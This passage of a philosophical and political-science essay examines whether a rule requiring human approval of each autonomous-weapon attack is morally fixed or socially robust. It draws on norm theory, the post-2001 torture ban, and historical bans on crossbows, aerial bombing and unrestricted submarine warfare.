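Cohen replies that the procedure itself needs a moral justification. If a villager's objection counts as much as a general's, that must be because people are free and equal, which is already a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini treat equality here as only a demand of reason, since someone who cannot prove that he is right has no grounds for excluding others who might be. Their argument seems least convincing in war, where an army that ignores villagers' objections may be cruel without obviously making a mistake in reasoning. They also admit they have only sketched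 how a method could yield rules of action.

Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, objects instead that adding an "if" can turn a rule that rests on a fact into one that doesn't, but the new rule explains nothing. "If operators catch more errors than they add, a person must approve each attack" holds whether or not operators do catch more, and it doesn't explain why errors matter. Kofman thinks the explanation sometimes comes from seeing what is valuable in light of the facts, without a more general principle. Someone who sees what a missile did to a family in a car may not need line 4 to understand what was wrong with the strike.

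Neither objection does much to show that C is a fixed rule. Even if the argument for C ultimately rests on a procedure or a direct perception of value, whether C follows still depends partly on facts about operators and machines.

### What "settled" means to a realist, a constructivist and a relativist

A moral realist believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and that we discover these truths. On this view, a moral question is settled if it has a true answer, even if nobody knows it yet. A realist can consistently believe that "do not kill the innocent" is a moral truth and that the rule requiring human control over weapons is just a useful rule.

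A constructivist would call a rule settled if every plausible version of the procedure produced it. Ronzoni and Valentini expect different versions to agree on some questions, such as whether to allow torture for fun, and disagree on others. The versions would surely also agree on whether to allow killing civilians for sport. C is less secure because the people in the procedure would have to consider how well machines perform, so they could accept C now and reject it in twenty years without being mistaken either time.

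For a relativist, moral rules are valid only relative to the standards of some society or group. A rule is settled if it is so embedded in those standards that members could not abandon it without abandoning much else. Being morally fixed is therefore close to being socially robust. War raises a difficulty for this view, because the army that launches a strike and the people it hits may have different standards. A relativist needs a wider society, perhaps an international one, whose standards cover both.

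Choosing among these views doesn't settle most disagreements about weapons. Under all three, whether operators catch more errors than they add is a factual question. People who hold any of them can also ask whether approving a swarm of drones once counts as approving each attack, and whether the commander or the drone does the killing. Anyone who condemns autonomous weapons for ignoring the individual target, but accepts artillery, has a possible inconsistency to explain. This applies to relativists too, since the standards of a single society can conflict.

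The views differ over how a change that everyone accepts could be wrong. Suppose that by 2050 every state has dropped C, nobody minds, and the machines kill more civilians than operators did. A realist can say that the whole world is wrong, and so can a constructivist if the people at risk could not reasonably have accepted the change. A relativist can criticise the world only by standards that it still holds. If these include a rule against killing civilians needlessly, as they may well, she can object as strongly as the others, but if that rule has also been dropped, she has no basis for objecting.

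### Does past change count against the rule?

Armies have abandoned earlier restrictions on weapons, but this alone does not show that the demand for human approval has no fixed basis, because what people believed and did in the past does not establish what was justified. Estimates of the Earth's age have grown from thousands of years to billions, though there was always a correct answer. A fixed principle can also produce different rules as the facts change. For example, doctors who wanted to cure their patients once bled them and now give them antibiotics.

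A moral norm's stability proves no more about whether it is right than a change in it does. Slavery lasted for millennia before people abolished it, and *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) quotes a historian who called it "the perennial institution."

The sceptic's better argument is that many people who defended the abandoned rules presumably felt certain about them too. If some of those rules had no good basis, feeling certain about C is poor evidence that it has one. This weakens the appeal to widespread repugnance at machine killing more than it weakens arguments whose steps we can check. Past change can also help us predict whether armies will keep C, if the old cases resemble the new one.

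The claim that a standard has changed can mean three things:

- **Change in belief:** people no longer accept the rule.
- **Change in application:** the principle stays the same, but it requires something different because the facts or cases are new.
- **Change in the principle:** what is right at the most basic level has itself become different.

If an army drops C because trials show that operators add errors, that is a change in application, but it is a change in belief if its officers simply get used to autonomous weapons and stop caring about approval. Realists usually deny that fundamental principles ever change, while relativists would say they change when a society's beliefs change deeply enough.

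A change in how a rule applies can be hard to see if it comes from a change in what one of the rule's terms means. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, which raised new questions about organ donation and led to a new definition of death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) uses "brain death" to show how moral concepts can shape the effects of a technology. "Attack" could be another such concept, because the more a single attack includes, the less C requires. Revising the concept would be reasonable if one approval still gave the protection C was meant to give, but otherwise people would be dropping C without admitting it.

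### How technology changes moral beliefs

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which technology changes morality. Technology can add options, make some options easier or harder to choose, create new relationships, alter what people expect of each other, shift the balance of power, and change how people perceive a situation. Danaher and Sætra describe changes in what people believe and do, and leave open whether moral truth ever changes.

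A new option can take away an excuse people used to have. Someone with only a landline could miss a call because she was out, but someone with a mobile may have to explain why she didn't answer. Similarly, a commander who loses a drone to jamming is unlucky if it can't continue without an operator, but if it can, her superiors may ask why she forbade it to.

Technology can also make a rule harder to follow or less risky to break. By some estimates, contraception cut the annual risk of pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and attitudes to sex outside marriage relaxed. Jamming makes it harder to insist on human approval, which may weaken the belief that approval matters.

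Technology can make moral harm harder to see by changing what people perceive. Danaher and Sætra suggest that killing from a drone may hide harms that are obvious at close range, and with an autonomous weapon there may be no operator watching. They also raise the hypothesis that technology tends to reduce immediate harms while increasing later ones that people overlook at first, as cars did by contributing to climate change. If autonomous weapons follow this pattern, early enthusiasm for them is a poor guide to the harm they will eventually do.

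These mechanisms can cause both good and bad changes. A couple who learn that contraception works have a reason to revise their view of the risks, but an officer who has merely stopped noticing what drones do has no new reason to care less.

### How to tell correction from erosion

A self-interested change can still be an improvement. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, cite the Roman emperor Caracalla, who extended citizenship to free men throughout the empire in 212, perhaps to raise taxes and recruit soldiers. They call such changes improvements from a moral point of view, but reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes in which people exercise or improve their moral capacities. An army that drops C only to get round jamming might, by luck, kill fewer civilians, but its motive is a reason to distrust its own account of the result.

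One test, therefore, is whether the army is responding to new information about the principle beneath the rule or to new incentives. Trials that produce 40 wrong targets with human approval and 10 without it provide such information, because the principle is to spare the innocent. The discovery that jamming defeats most drones that wait for approval is also information, but about the military disadvantage of following the rule.

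That disadvantage can matter morally, for instance to a country resisting an invasion. But a government that drops C for this reason is overriding the rule rather than correcting it. It should admit that something has been lost and require approval again when the jamming stops, whereas a government that had corrected a mistake would have no reason to bring approval back.

Fear makes incentives and information hard to separate. Buchanan and Powell argue that concern for outsiders tends to shrink when people face severe threats or believe they do, and that leaders may benefit from spreading that belief. If each side thinks the other has already stopped requiring human approval, both may do so, even if both were initially wrong. Buchanan and Powell do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. It also concerns whom morality protects, so it applies to C only if dropping approval means caring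 less about the people on the other side. Still, it is a good reason to check claims about a rival's weapons before relaxing the rule.

Another test is whether the people who bear the risk could accept the change. Suppose dropping human approval saves many of the army's drones but raises the number of wrong targets from 40 to 60. The villagers could reasonably refuse, because they would suffer the extra 20 strikes while the army benefits. If the number fell from 40 to 10, they might well agree, though they might still insist that somebody be held responsible for the 10. Enemy soldiers will object to any effective weapon, so a fairer test is what terms both armies would accept before they knew whose machines were better.

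Letting the army answer on the villagers' behalf is risky. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) studied the American abolitionist movement and concluded that power biases moral beliefs, and that arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to overcome it. One country's history can't establish a general law, but an army judging what villagers ought to tolerate has the kind of power that worries her. She recommends correcting for bias and learning from "experiments in living", in which people try a different way of doing things. If an experiment with weapons failed, the villagers would suffer the harm without having agreed to the experiment.

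The revised rule should also be consistent with our other judgments. Philosophers check this with a method called reflective equilibrium, in which we revise general principles or judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Mandle thinks Cohen leaves too little room for this method, because our most secure judgments already assume facts about human life. The philosopher Tom Hurka replied in a comment that the method is a way of finding out which principles are true, whereas Cohen was asking what makes them true. Similarly, a falling ball gives us evidence of the gravity that makes it fall. If Hurka is right, Cohen's followers can use reflective equilibrium too.

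For example, an official who wants to drop C in a foreign valley might ask whether she would accept the same weapon, with the same error rate, against enemy troops in her own capital. If she would not, she needs a relevant difference between the two places, and the bystanders' nationality is not one. But consistency alone is not enough, because excluding the victims from a rule makes it easier to reconcile with persecution. Buchanan and Powell describe a teachers' manual from Nazi Germany that told teachers to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils and to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades".

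Finally, we can ask whether a government would still endorse the change if a rival gained from it. A government with the best recognition software may say that human approval is outdated. Suppose instead that its rival had the better software and its own strength was skilled operators. If it would then call approval a basic requirement of humanity, its present opinion follows its interests. The opinion could still be correct, but the government's support is not evidence for it. A change can also pass this test and be wrong. Two rivals might both gain from dropping approval while they fight in a third country whose civilians bear the risk.

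## How researchers judge whether an international norm is stable

Political scientists have studied many international norms, such as the bans on torture and commercial whaling, to find out what keeps them in place. Their methods can be used to judge whether a norm is socially robust, but not whether it is right. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) observe in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that the people who promote a norm always consider it good, and that slavery depended on the belief, shared by many people who owned no slaves, that it was appropriate.

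### From campaign to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms. In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

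If the entrepreneurs win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point. This rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it, or about 65 of today's United Nations members. Which states adopt it also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. As landmine producers, France and Britain were critical to banning the mines, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. For human control over weapons, the critical states are presumably those that can build autonomous weapons.

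After the tipping point, the norm enters a cascade, in which governments adopt it quickly, often without pressure at home. They do so because other governments praise those that join and criticise those that don't, and because leaders want to belong and to be well thought of. Women's suffrage spread this way. Twenty countries gave women the vote in the 82 years between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

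The last stage is internalisation, when people follow the norm without thinking about it. Professional training and habit help bring this about. An officer who had internalised C, the rule that a person approves each attack, would not think of launching without approval, so she would not weigh the rule against the risk of jamming. Internalised norms are powerful but hard to study because people rarely discuss them.

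### Why norms stall or decline

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, with much less success abroad. One explanation that Finnemore and Sikkink report is that campaigns spread best across cultures when they concern legal equality or bodily harm to innocent people, especially if the cause of the harm is obvious. A campaign for human control can point to a family killed when a weapon struck the wrong car, but it is much less obvious that the lack of an operator's approval caused their deaths, since an operator might have approved the strike too. Clear and specific norms may also do better than ambiguous ones, which would be a disadvantage for "meaningful human control".

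These are only hypotheses, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that no theory explains why norms tip or predicts when they will. In practice, researchers identify a tipping point after the cascade has happened, so counting the states that support a norm today is a poor way to forecast its success.

The life cycle also has no stage for decline. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) criticizes such models for leaving out conflict once a norm is established. One of its examples is the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states must protect their populations from atrocities such as genocide and that other states must act if they fail. Governments adopted it by consensus at a United Nations summit in 2005, which put support far above any threshold of one third, but several backed away within a year.

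In 2012, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn explained how norms decline, having studied cases such as the norm against using mercenaries, which they consider dead. As Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarise it, erosion starts when somebody breaks a norm and nobody punishes the violation. If an army sent out drones that choose their own targets and suffered no penalty, its rivals would see that they could break the rule of human control unpunished, and they would do the same. Eventually people would stop describing such attacks as violations, and the norm would have disappeared.

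Deitelhoff and Zimmermann note that Panke and Petersohn did not investigate this last step in their cases. This step is crucial because widespread, unpunished violations are not enough to end a norm. In many cities, for example, the police solve few burglaries, but people there still consider burglary unacceptable.

### Four indicators of robustness

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann introduced the idea of norm robustness in a 2019 article, "Norms under Challenge". They proposed judging it by four indicators: what actors say about the norm, how third parties react when somebody breaks it, whether actors comply with it, and whether they implement it in rules and institutions. The encyclopedia entry *Norms in International Relations* (2026) lists robustness among the field's main concepts. The table applies the four indicators to C.

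| Indicator | What we would see if C were strong | What we would see if C were weak |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance in what actors say | Governments affirm C, and those accused of breaking it deny this or plead a special exception | Governments say openly that nobody should have to follow C |
| Reactions of third parties | Uninvolved states, and even allies, condemn an army that attacks without approval | Other states ignore the attack or copy it |
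| Compliance | Armies seek approval even when jamming makes them lose drones as a result | Armies stop seeking approval when it becomes costly |
| Implementation | Laws, manuals and training require approval, and somebody checks that it happens | C appears in speeches, but no order or procedure mentions it |

On the first indicator, a state's excuses for breaking a norm count as evidence for the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink cite American officials, who explained why they needed to keep using landmines in Korea. The officials would have had no need to explain this if they had not recognised a norm against landmines.

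Silence is harder to interpret, since governments may say nothing about a norm because they take it for granted or because they have forgotten it. *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer 2025), a chapter in a book on disputes over international law, treats silence as indecision while several interpretations are competing, and as tacit approval once one is about to prevail. A state that disagrees at that stage has a reason to object, because its silence might help set a precedent that binds it later. This inference is reasonable when diplomats know what is happening, but it works badly for secret or technical changes, which they may not notice.

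The indicators can also conflict. A government may affirm C at every conference while its army ignores it. Another may never have endorsed C but comply perfectly because its army has no weapon that can select targets. A researcher who looked only at speeches would overestimate the first government's commitment, and one who looked only at conduct would overestimate the second's.

### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

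Governments that argue about a norm may be disputing its application or its validity. In a dispute over application, they accept the norm but disagree about whether or how it covers a case. For human control over weapons, they might disagree about whether one approval is enough for a swarm of drones. In a dispute over validity, they disagree about whether anyone should accept the norm at all, as when a general says that human approval is outdated because wars are now faster.

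Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over whether a norm is valid do more damage than disputes over how to apply it. No one drafting a rule can foresee every situation, so people have to argue about how to apply it, and the argument may make the rule more precise. In 2008, after a cyclone hit Myanmar and its military rulers refused foreign help, the French foreign minister wanted to invoke the responsibility to protect. Other governments disagreed, and the argument made clear that the principle does not cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for massive harm to its people. But if people come to doubt that a norm is legitimate at all, they have no reason to call a breach a violation or to condemn it.

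Deitelhoff and Zimmermann use whaling as an example of a dispute that got worse. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and by the end of the decade it had stopped. The argument then moved from how the moratorium applied to whether whaling should be banned at all, and the two researchers concluded that the norm was in trouble. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

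The whaling case fits their theory, but it doesn't show that the change in argument caused the decline. American threats had helped to end commercial whaling. The United States could ban seafood imports from whaling countries or stop them from fishing in its waters, but it had no fishing rights left to withhold after 1988, when it reduced foreign allocations to zero. Whaling states may have challenged the ban more boldly because they no longer faced that penalty.

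Later studies have mostly supported the distinction, with qualifications. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) compared six cases in *International Norm Disputes* and found that a norm tends to weaken when challengers dispute the validity of its core claims, and to stay robust when they dispute its application, provided that dispute does not become permanent. In the recent cases, challengers turned against the norm itself when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly, whereas in the historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered. The warning about permanent disputes is relevant here because governments have been discussing what human control means since 2014.

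Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, warn that arguments over how a norm applies may conceal a more fundamental challenge to it, or gradually hollow it out. A government could do this to C by stretching what it counts as a single attack. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, studied the rules of international criminal law, looking at rebel groups, campaigners and ordinary people as well as states. They found that the core norms were robust, but saw hints of growing disputes over where these norms apply, which they took as a possible sign of decay.

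Stimmer divides disagreements differently, separating the norm people cite from the action they say it requires. She argues that agreement on the norm produces a more stable outcome than agreement on the action alone. Suppose two governments both make operators approve each attack, one because it thinks a person must always decide and the other because its recognition software is poor. Their agreement will end when the software improves. Two governments that both accept C but disagree about swarms have a better basis for a lasting settlement. However, Stimmer's evidence comes from well-established international law, so her theory may not hold for a rule that no treaty contains.

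### Norms made by practice

In all these theories, norms change mainly because people argue about them or break them. In "Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations" (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss objected that researchers had paid too much attention to deliberation and too little to practice. They distinguish fundamental norms, such as the protection of civilians, from procedural norms, which are standards for how to do a job properly. They argue that developing and using autonomous weapons can create new procedural norms that conflict with fundamental ones and with what the public expects.

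Air defence is the obvious place to look for this. Suppose missiles become so fast that an operator has three seconds to approve a shot. Engineers add a mode that fires unless the operator objects, and crews who use it survive more often. Instructors then teach that mode as the correct procedure. Ten years later, a diplomat who has to define "appropriate" human judgment describes what crews already do. Nobody has renounced human control, and most of those involved never thought they were making a moral choice.

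A change of this kind might not show up in any of the four indicators. Governments would still affirm human control, crews would comply with it as they had come to understand it, the manuals would mention it, and other states would see nothing to condemn. To detect the change, a researcher would have to define approval before looking at the evidence, and keep that definition when the armies changed theirs.

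Still, a common practice isn't necessarily a norm, so evidence that an army uses a weapon in a certain way is not enough to show that a norm exists. Soldiers may skip a tedious check every day even though they agree that they ought to do it. Finnemore and Sikkink say that norms differ from other rules because people feel they ought to follow them, and that we recognise a violation by the disapproval it causes. By that test, using the firing mode has become a norm when officers criticise a crew for switching it off. Bode and Huelss are right that this could happen without any campaign or public debate, and Finnemore and Sikkink also allow that changes in procedure can alter norms inadvertently.

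### The ban on torture after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American interrogators used methods such as waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. A Justice Department memo of August 2002 defined physical pain as torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. In a 2009 article on the "slow death" of the norm against torture, Ryder McKeown argued that the United States was undermining the worldwide ban. In his view, officials who challenge a norm can cause a crisis of legitimacy, and even if the norm's defenders restore most of its standing, the public challenge itself leaves it weaker. A ban that allows no exceptions seems especially vulnerable, because people who discuss when torture might be justified have already stopped treating it as unthinkable.

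American leaders largely continued to accept the ban on torture in their public statements. President George W. Bush repeatedly said that the United States did not torture. Stimmer points out that such statements were too vague to show which treatment he considered legal, but they did signal a general commitment to the ban. The memo disputed the definition of torture without disputing that torture was wrong. This was formally a dispute over how to apply the ban, but the memo's definition was so narrow that the ban would have protected prisoners from very little.

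Third parties reacted unevenly. Some European governments secretly helped the CIA, but the United Nations Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the 1984 Convention against Torture, found that the United States had violated the ban. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights also held Poland responsible for its part in the secret detentions. According to Lesch and colleagues, the American challenge did not spread to other states. Stimmer adds that the United States largely dropped its disputed interpretations once criticism intensified.

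Compliance with the ban on torture was poor while the CIA's interrogation programme lasted. President Obama ended the programme by executive order in January 2009, but compliance was still not good worldwide. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, notes that states, including democracies, have repeatedly broken the ban throughout its history. Someone judging by compliance alone might have concluded in almost any decade that the norm no longer held.

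The rules for implementing the ban became stricter. In 2008, after disputes with the United States and earlier with Israel, the Committee issued a general comment confirming that the ban was absolute and clarifying its scope. In 2015 the US Congress restricted interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual. Enforcement was much weaker, since no senior American official was prosecuted.

By about 2015, the torture ban had recovered or become stronger on three of the four indicators, and compliance had returned to its earlier mediocre level. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that claims of norm death are generally mistaken because researchers treat a norm as separate from the larger structures around it and rely too much on compliance. The torture ban fits their argument, because several human rights treaties contain it and the American memo left all of them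 in force.

Lesch goes further and argues that violations helped to develop the ban on torture. In the 1960s and 1970s, European human rights bodies considered whether Greece and the United Kingdom had tortured prisoners, and their definition of torture shaped the 1984 Convention against Torture. Their rulings also left it unclear how severe ill-treatment must be to count as torture, so they did not strengthen the ban in every respect. In his view, a violation helps to develop a norm when an institution establishes the facts and declares that somebody broke the norm.

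The type of institution may also matter. Lesch and colleagues compare the American case with the dispute between African states and the International Criminal Court, which began after the Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president in 2009. They argue that the Court and the UN Security Council, both more hierarchical than the Committee, were unresponsive to African criticism, so the criticism grew more radical and spread. With only two cases, it is hard to rule out other explanations. For example, many governments may have found it easier to condemn waterboarding than to support the arrest of a sitting president.

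McKeown seems to have been wrong about where the norm was heading. He could still be right that the public challenge did some lasting harm, since nobody knows how strong the ban would be today without that challenge.

### Judging a norm before its test

The indicators are much better at explaining what has already happened to a norm than at predicting what will happen to it. McKeown published his argument in the year the American programme ended, while his critics had more than a decade of further evidence. The evidence available in the late 1980s also supported observers who thought a whaling ban had taken hold.

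Researchers also disagree about how to combine the indicators. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, find that assessments of robustness vary widely and reach competing conclusions. Researchers can't use the four indicators or the life cycle to determine how much praise in speeches makes up for a given number of violations. Surveys of individuals don't settle this either, because people can change their minds while governments keep the norm, or the other way round.

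For C, outsiders also may not be able to see a violation. A doctor can examine a torture victim, but someone who finds a burnt-out truck usually can't tell whether an operator or the software chose it as a target. Lesch observes that it has often been hard to determine whether autonomous weapons violate a norm, which prevents others from clarifying the norm. No committee is charged with inspecting the drones' records, either. If other states don't react to such attacks, it may be because they don't know about them.

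Finally, a norm may look robust because states have never had to give anything up to follow it. Switzerland, which has no coast, complies with the whaling moratorium, but that isn't evidence that it would give up a profitable whaling fleet. Most states that support human control over weapons have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up. An army that loses drones to jamming because it won't let them choose their own targets is therefore better evidence that C is robust than many governments that own no such drones. Version D, the rule that a person decides on any nuclear launch, may never have been tested in a comparable way, since no government is known to have faced an attack so fast that waiting for a human decision would have prevented it from responding.

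## Earlier weapon rules that gave way

Three older rules restricted crossbows, bombs dropped from the air and submarines, but armies or navies ended up using each weapon in the way its rule forbade. These cases show how weapon rules fail and whether the people who broke them also gave up the moral principle behind them, but we can't infer from three failures how often such rules fail.

### Crossbows and bows, 1139

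In April 1139 Pope Innocent II led a council in Rome that at least five hundred churchmen attended, according to EWTN's *Second Lateran Council (1139)*. Its 29th canon, or church law, forbade using the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" against Christians, on pain of expulsion from the Church. The ban covered ordinary bows as well as crossbows, though people often remember only the crossbow. It did not forbid using either weapon against non-Christians.

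The only reason given in the canon is that the art is hateful to God. The same council renewed the Truce of God, which forbade fighting on certain days, and condemned tournaments, so the bishops probably wanted Christians to kill each other less. The text doesn't mention the popular explanation that nobles feared a weapon with which a commoner could kill a knight. Some commentators have thought the canon was aimed at shooting contests.

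The Church considered the ban binding on every Catholic ruler. But crossbows could pierce armour and were excellent for defending castles, and a king who gave them up could not count on his neighbours to do the same. Historians generally think the ban had little effect. Richard I of England employed crossbowmen against the French and died of a crossbow wound in 1199. The French court poet William the Breton thought this a fitting death, because he believed Richard had taught the French to use the weapon. Armies in France had used crossbows long before, so William was almost certainly wrong about Richard's role, but his verses suggest that the weapon still had a bad name sixty years after the council. In Magna Carta (1215), King John promised to send away his foreign crossbowmen, though his barons objected to them as foreign mercenaries.

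Kings seem to have felt little need to justify themselves. Some church lawyers later read an exception for just wars into the canon. Because nearly every ruler thinks his own war is just, this exception left very little of the ban. The text remained in church law long after the practice ended, and Pope Gregory IX included it in his law collection of 1234, nearly a century after the council. Nobody is known to have argued that killing fellow Christians was harmless, so the principle apparently survived, but the evidence is too thin to show how much anyone cared about it.

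### Bombs from balloons, 1899 and 1907

The next ban was temporary from the start. At The Hague in July 1899, governments agreed for five years not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", according to *Declaration (IV,1)* in the treaty database of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Russia had proposed the topic the previous December. Armies had until then used balloons only on a small scale, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, but people were already speculating about future aircraft.

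The declaration cites the sentiments of an 1868 agreement against small explosive bullets, which governments had condemned for causing needless suffering, but an argument about accuracy decided how long the ban would last. Delegates first favoured a permanent ban. William Crozier, an American army captain, replied that nobody could steer the balloons of 1899, so their bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike, but that a later aircraft might hit the decisive point of a battle and shorten the fighting. Because his objection depended on the weapon's known faults, he persuaded the conference to ban it only for as long as those faults were likely to last.

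The declaration applied only to wars between its parties, and Britain did not sign it. It expired in September 1905, before anyone had a useful bomber, so states had given up almost nothing by keeping it.

In October 1907 governments renewed the ban until the end of a Third Peace Conference. The UK Government's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) records that Britain joined this time and ratified in November 1909. But airships could now be steered, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia declined to sign. The First World War prevented the third conference from meeting, so the renewed ban has technically never expired, though this makes no practical difference. The same governments were much more willing to accept a general principle. Their 1907 regulations on land war forbade bombarding undefended towns "by whatever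 means", a phrase the delegates added with aircraft in mind.

In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya. During the First World War German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain, while British and French aircraft bombed German towns. A commission of jurists drafted rules against terror bombing in 1923, but governments never made them binding. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the warring countries not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that month and Rotterdam the following May. Britain began attacking industrial targets in Germany the day after the Rotterdam raid, and both sides called many of their later raids reprisals.

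By the Second World War, bombing was still not as accurate as Crozier had hoped. A British study in August 1941 found that only about one in three bombers whose crews reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the Air Staff directed British bombers against the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, partly because a city was the smallest target that most crews could reliably find at night. Inaccuracy, the reason for the 1899 ban, had become a reason to bomb whole cities. British raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed more than 30,000 people, and an American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 80,000 to 100,000.

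Even while British aircraft were bombing cities in the Second World War, ministers told Parliament that they attacked military and industrial targets. The ministers probably would not have said this if they had thought the public no longer objected to killing civilians on purpose. In 1977, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibited bombardment that treats separate military targets in a city as a single target. States never restored the earlier ban on dropping bombs from the air, but the protocol reaffirmed the principle of protecting civilians from deliberate attack in more precise terms than before.

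### Submarines and merchant crews

The submarine rules are the closest parallel to C, the rule that a person approves each attack, because both require a step before each attack that could take away the weapon's main advantage. Under Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine that met a merchant ship had to follow the same rules as a surface warship. It could not sink the ship before putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather allowed and land or another ship was near. Mallison and Mallison explain in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* that the parties kept this article without a time limit when the rest of the treaty ended in 1936.

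The moral objection to sinking merchant ships without warning was that their sailors were civilians. German submarines had done this in the First World War, and it was largely why the United States entered the war in 1917. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, Britain's Lord Lee called the submarine a weapon of "murder and piracy" and proposed to abolish it. Britain depended on the world's largest merchant fleet and would have gained more than anyone from abolition, but Lee denied any selfish motive. The American delegation's advisers predicted that the public would bring down any administration that tried to approve unlimited submarine warfare.

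All the main naval powers accepted the rule on submarine warfare, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* lists 53 parties. Germany accepted it whether or not all other powers adhered to it, according to Hansard (1935), the record of the British Parliament.

Naval officers doubted early on that submarine crews could obey the rule to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine is safe only while it is hidden, and it has no room for another ship's crew. According to an article the U.S. Naval Institute published in January 1932, a submarine might surface and search a ship, then have to let it go because there was nowhere safe to put the people on board. Meanwhile, the ship could ram the submarine, shell it or give away its position. According to the Naval Submarine League, Hyman Rickover, who later headed the US Navy's nuclear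 propulsion programme, argued in 1935 that navies would have to abandon the rules whatever the treaties said.

The treaties also neither forbade merchant ships to carry guns nor defined what a merchant ship was. In Washington the American senator Elihu Root had opposed a definition, saying that no term in international law was better understood. However, the lawyers who drafted Article 22 recorded that it did not protect a ship while it was taking part in hostilities.

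*The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, written by three American naval officers and published by the Navy Department Library, describes how Germany abandoned the rule in steps. German submarines began the war under orders that included the treaty's limits. From 24 September 1939 they were allowed to attack a ship that used its radio when told to stop, and by 17 October, as the Mallisons report, they were allowed to attack any enemy merchant ship without warning. In November Germany declared a danger zone in which neutral ships sailed at their own risk. Soon its captains were torpedoing neutral ships in shallow water. They had instructions to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake and to falsify their logs so that the sinkings would be blamed on mines.

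Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, said that Germany was only retaliating against Britain, which was arming its merchant ships, having them report submarines by radio, and trying to starve Germany with a blockade. The American officers thought his argument had some merit, but also that Germany had been "prepared and anxious" to escape the treaty. The false logs also weaken his claim, since a government that believed it had a right to sink neutral ships could have said so. The lies are some evidence that the norm still mattered in 1939, at least to the neutral countries whose reaction Germany feared.

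The United States gave up the rule within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when the chief of naval operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Holwitt (2009), in *The Victory of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, shows that naval officers had been planning the campaign for about a year, almost without consulting civilian leaders, and that the order was not a reprisal. The officers meant to cut off the imports Japan needed to fight. Japan had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship within minutes of the attack, but policymakers in Washington probably didn't know that when the order was given.

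The campaign worked. American submarines sank 1,113 merchant ships, about 27,000 of Japan's 122,000 merchant sailors died, and hunger killed an unknown number of people on land. Yet the US Navy never announced a new rule. In April 1944 it reissued its instructions on the law of naval warfare, which still required submariners to obey Article 22.

No order defined the limits of the captains' new freedom, so they had to decide for themselves. Slade Cutter sank three fishing boats in three days, left no survivors, and was disgusted. He asked his admiral for guidance, and the admiral told him to follow his conscience. Cutter left fishing boats alone after that, but other captains did not. In January 1943 Dudley Morton sank a troop transport and had his crew fire on the people in the water and in the lifeboats. He reasoned that every soldier who got ashore might kill an American, and he pointed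 out that area bombing killed civilians too. Many of the people his crew fired on were Indian prisoners of war from the Allied side. The sinking and its aftermath killed 195 Indians and 87 Japanese, and nobody disciplined Morton.

Dönitz also used the bombing of cities to excuse what he did at sea. In September 1942 an American aircraft bombed a German submarine that was towing lifeboats full of survivors from the British troopship Laconia. Dönitz then ordered his captains to stop rescuing people and to be harsh, on the grounds that the enemy showed no regard for women and children when bombing German cities.

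### Dönitz at Nuremberg

After the war, the Allies' tribunal at Nuremberg tried Dönitz for, among other things, breaking the 1936 submarine rules. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Nimitz replied that American submarines had attacked merchant ships in the war zones without warning, and that they generally did not rescue survivors if doing so added undue danger to the submarine or kept it from its mission.

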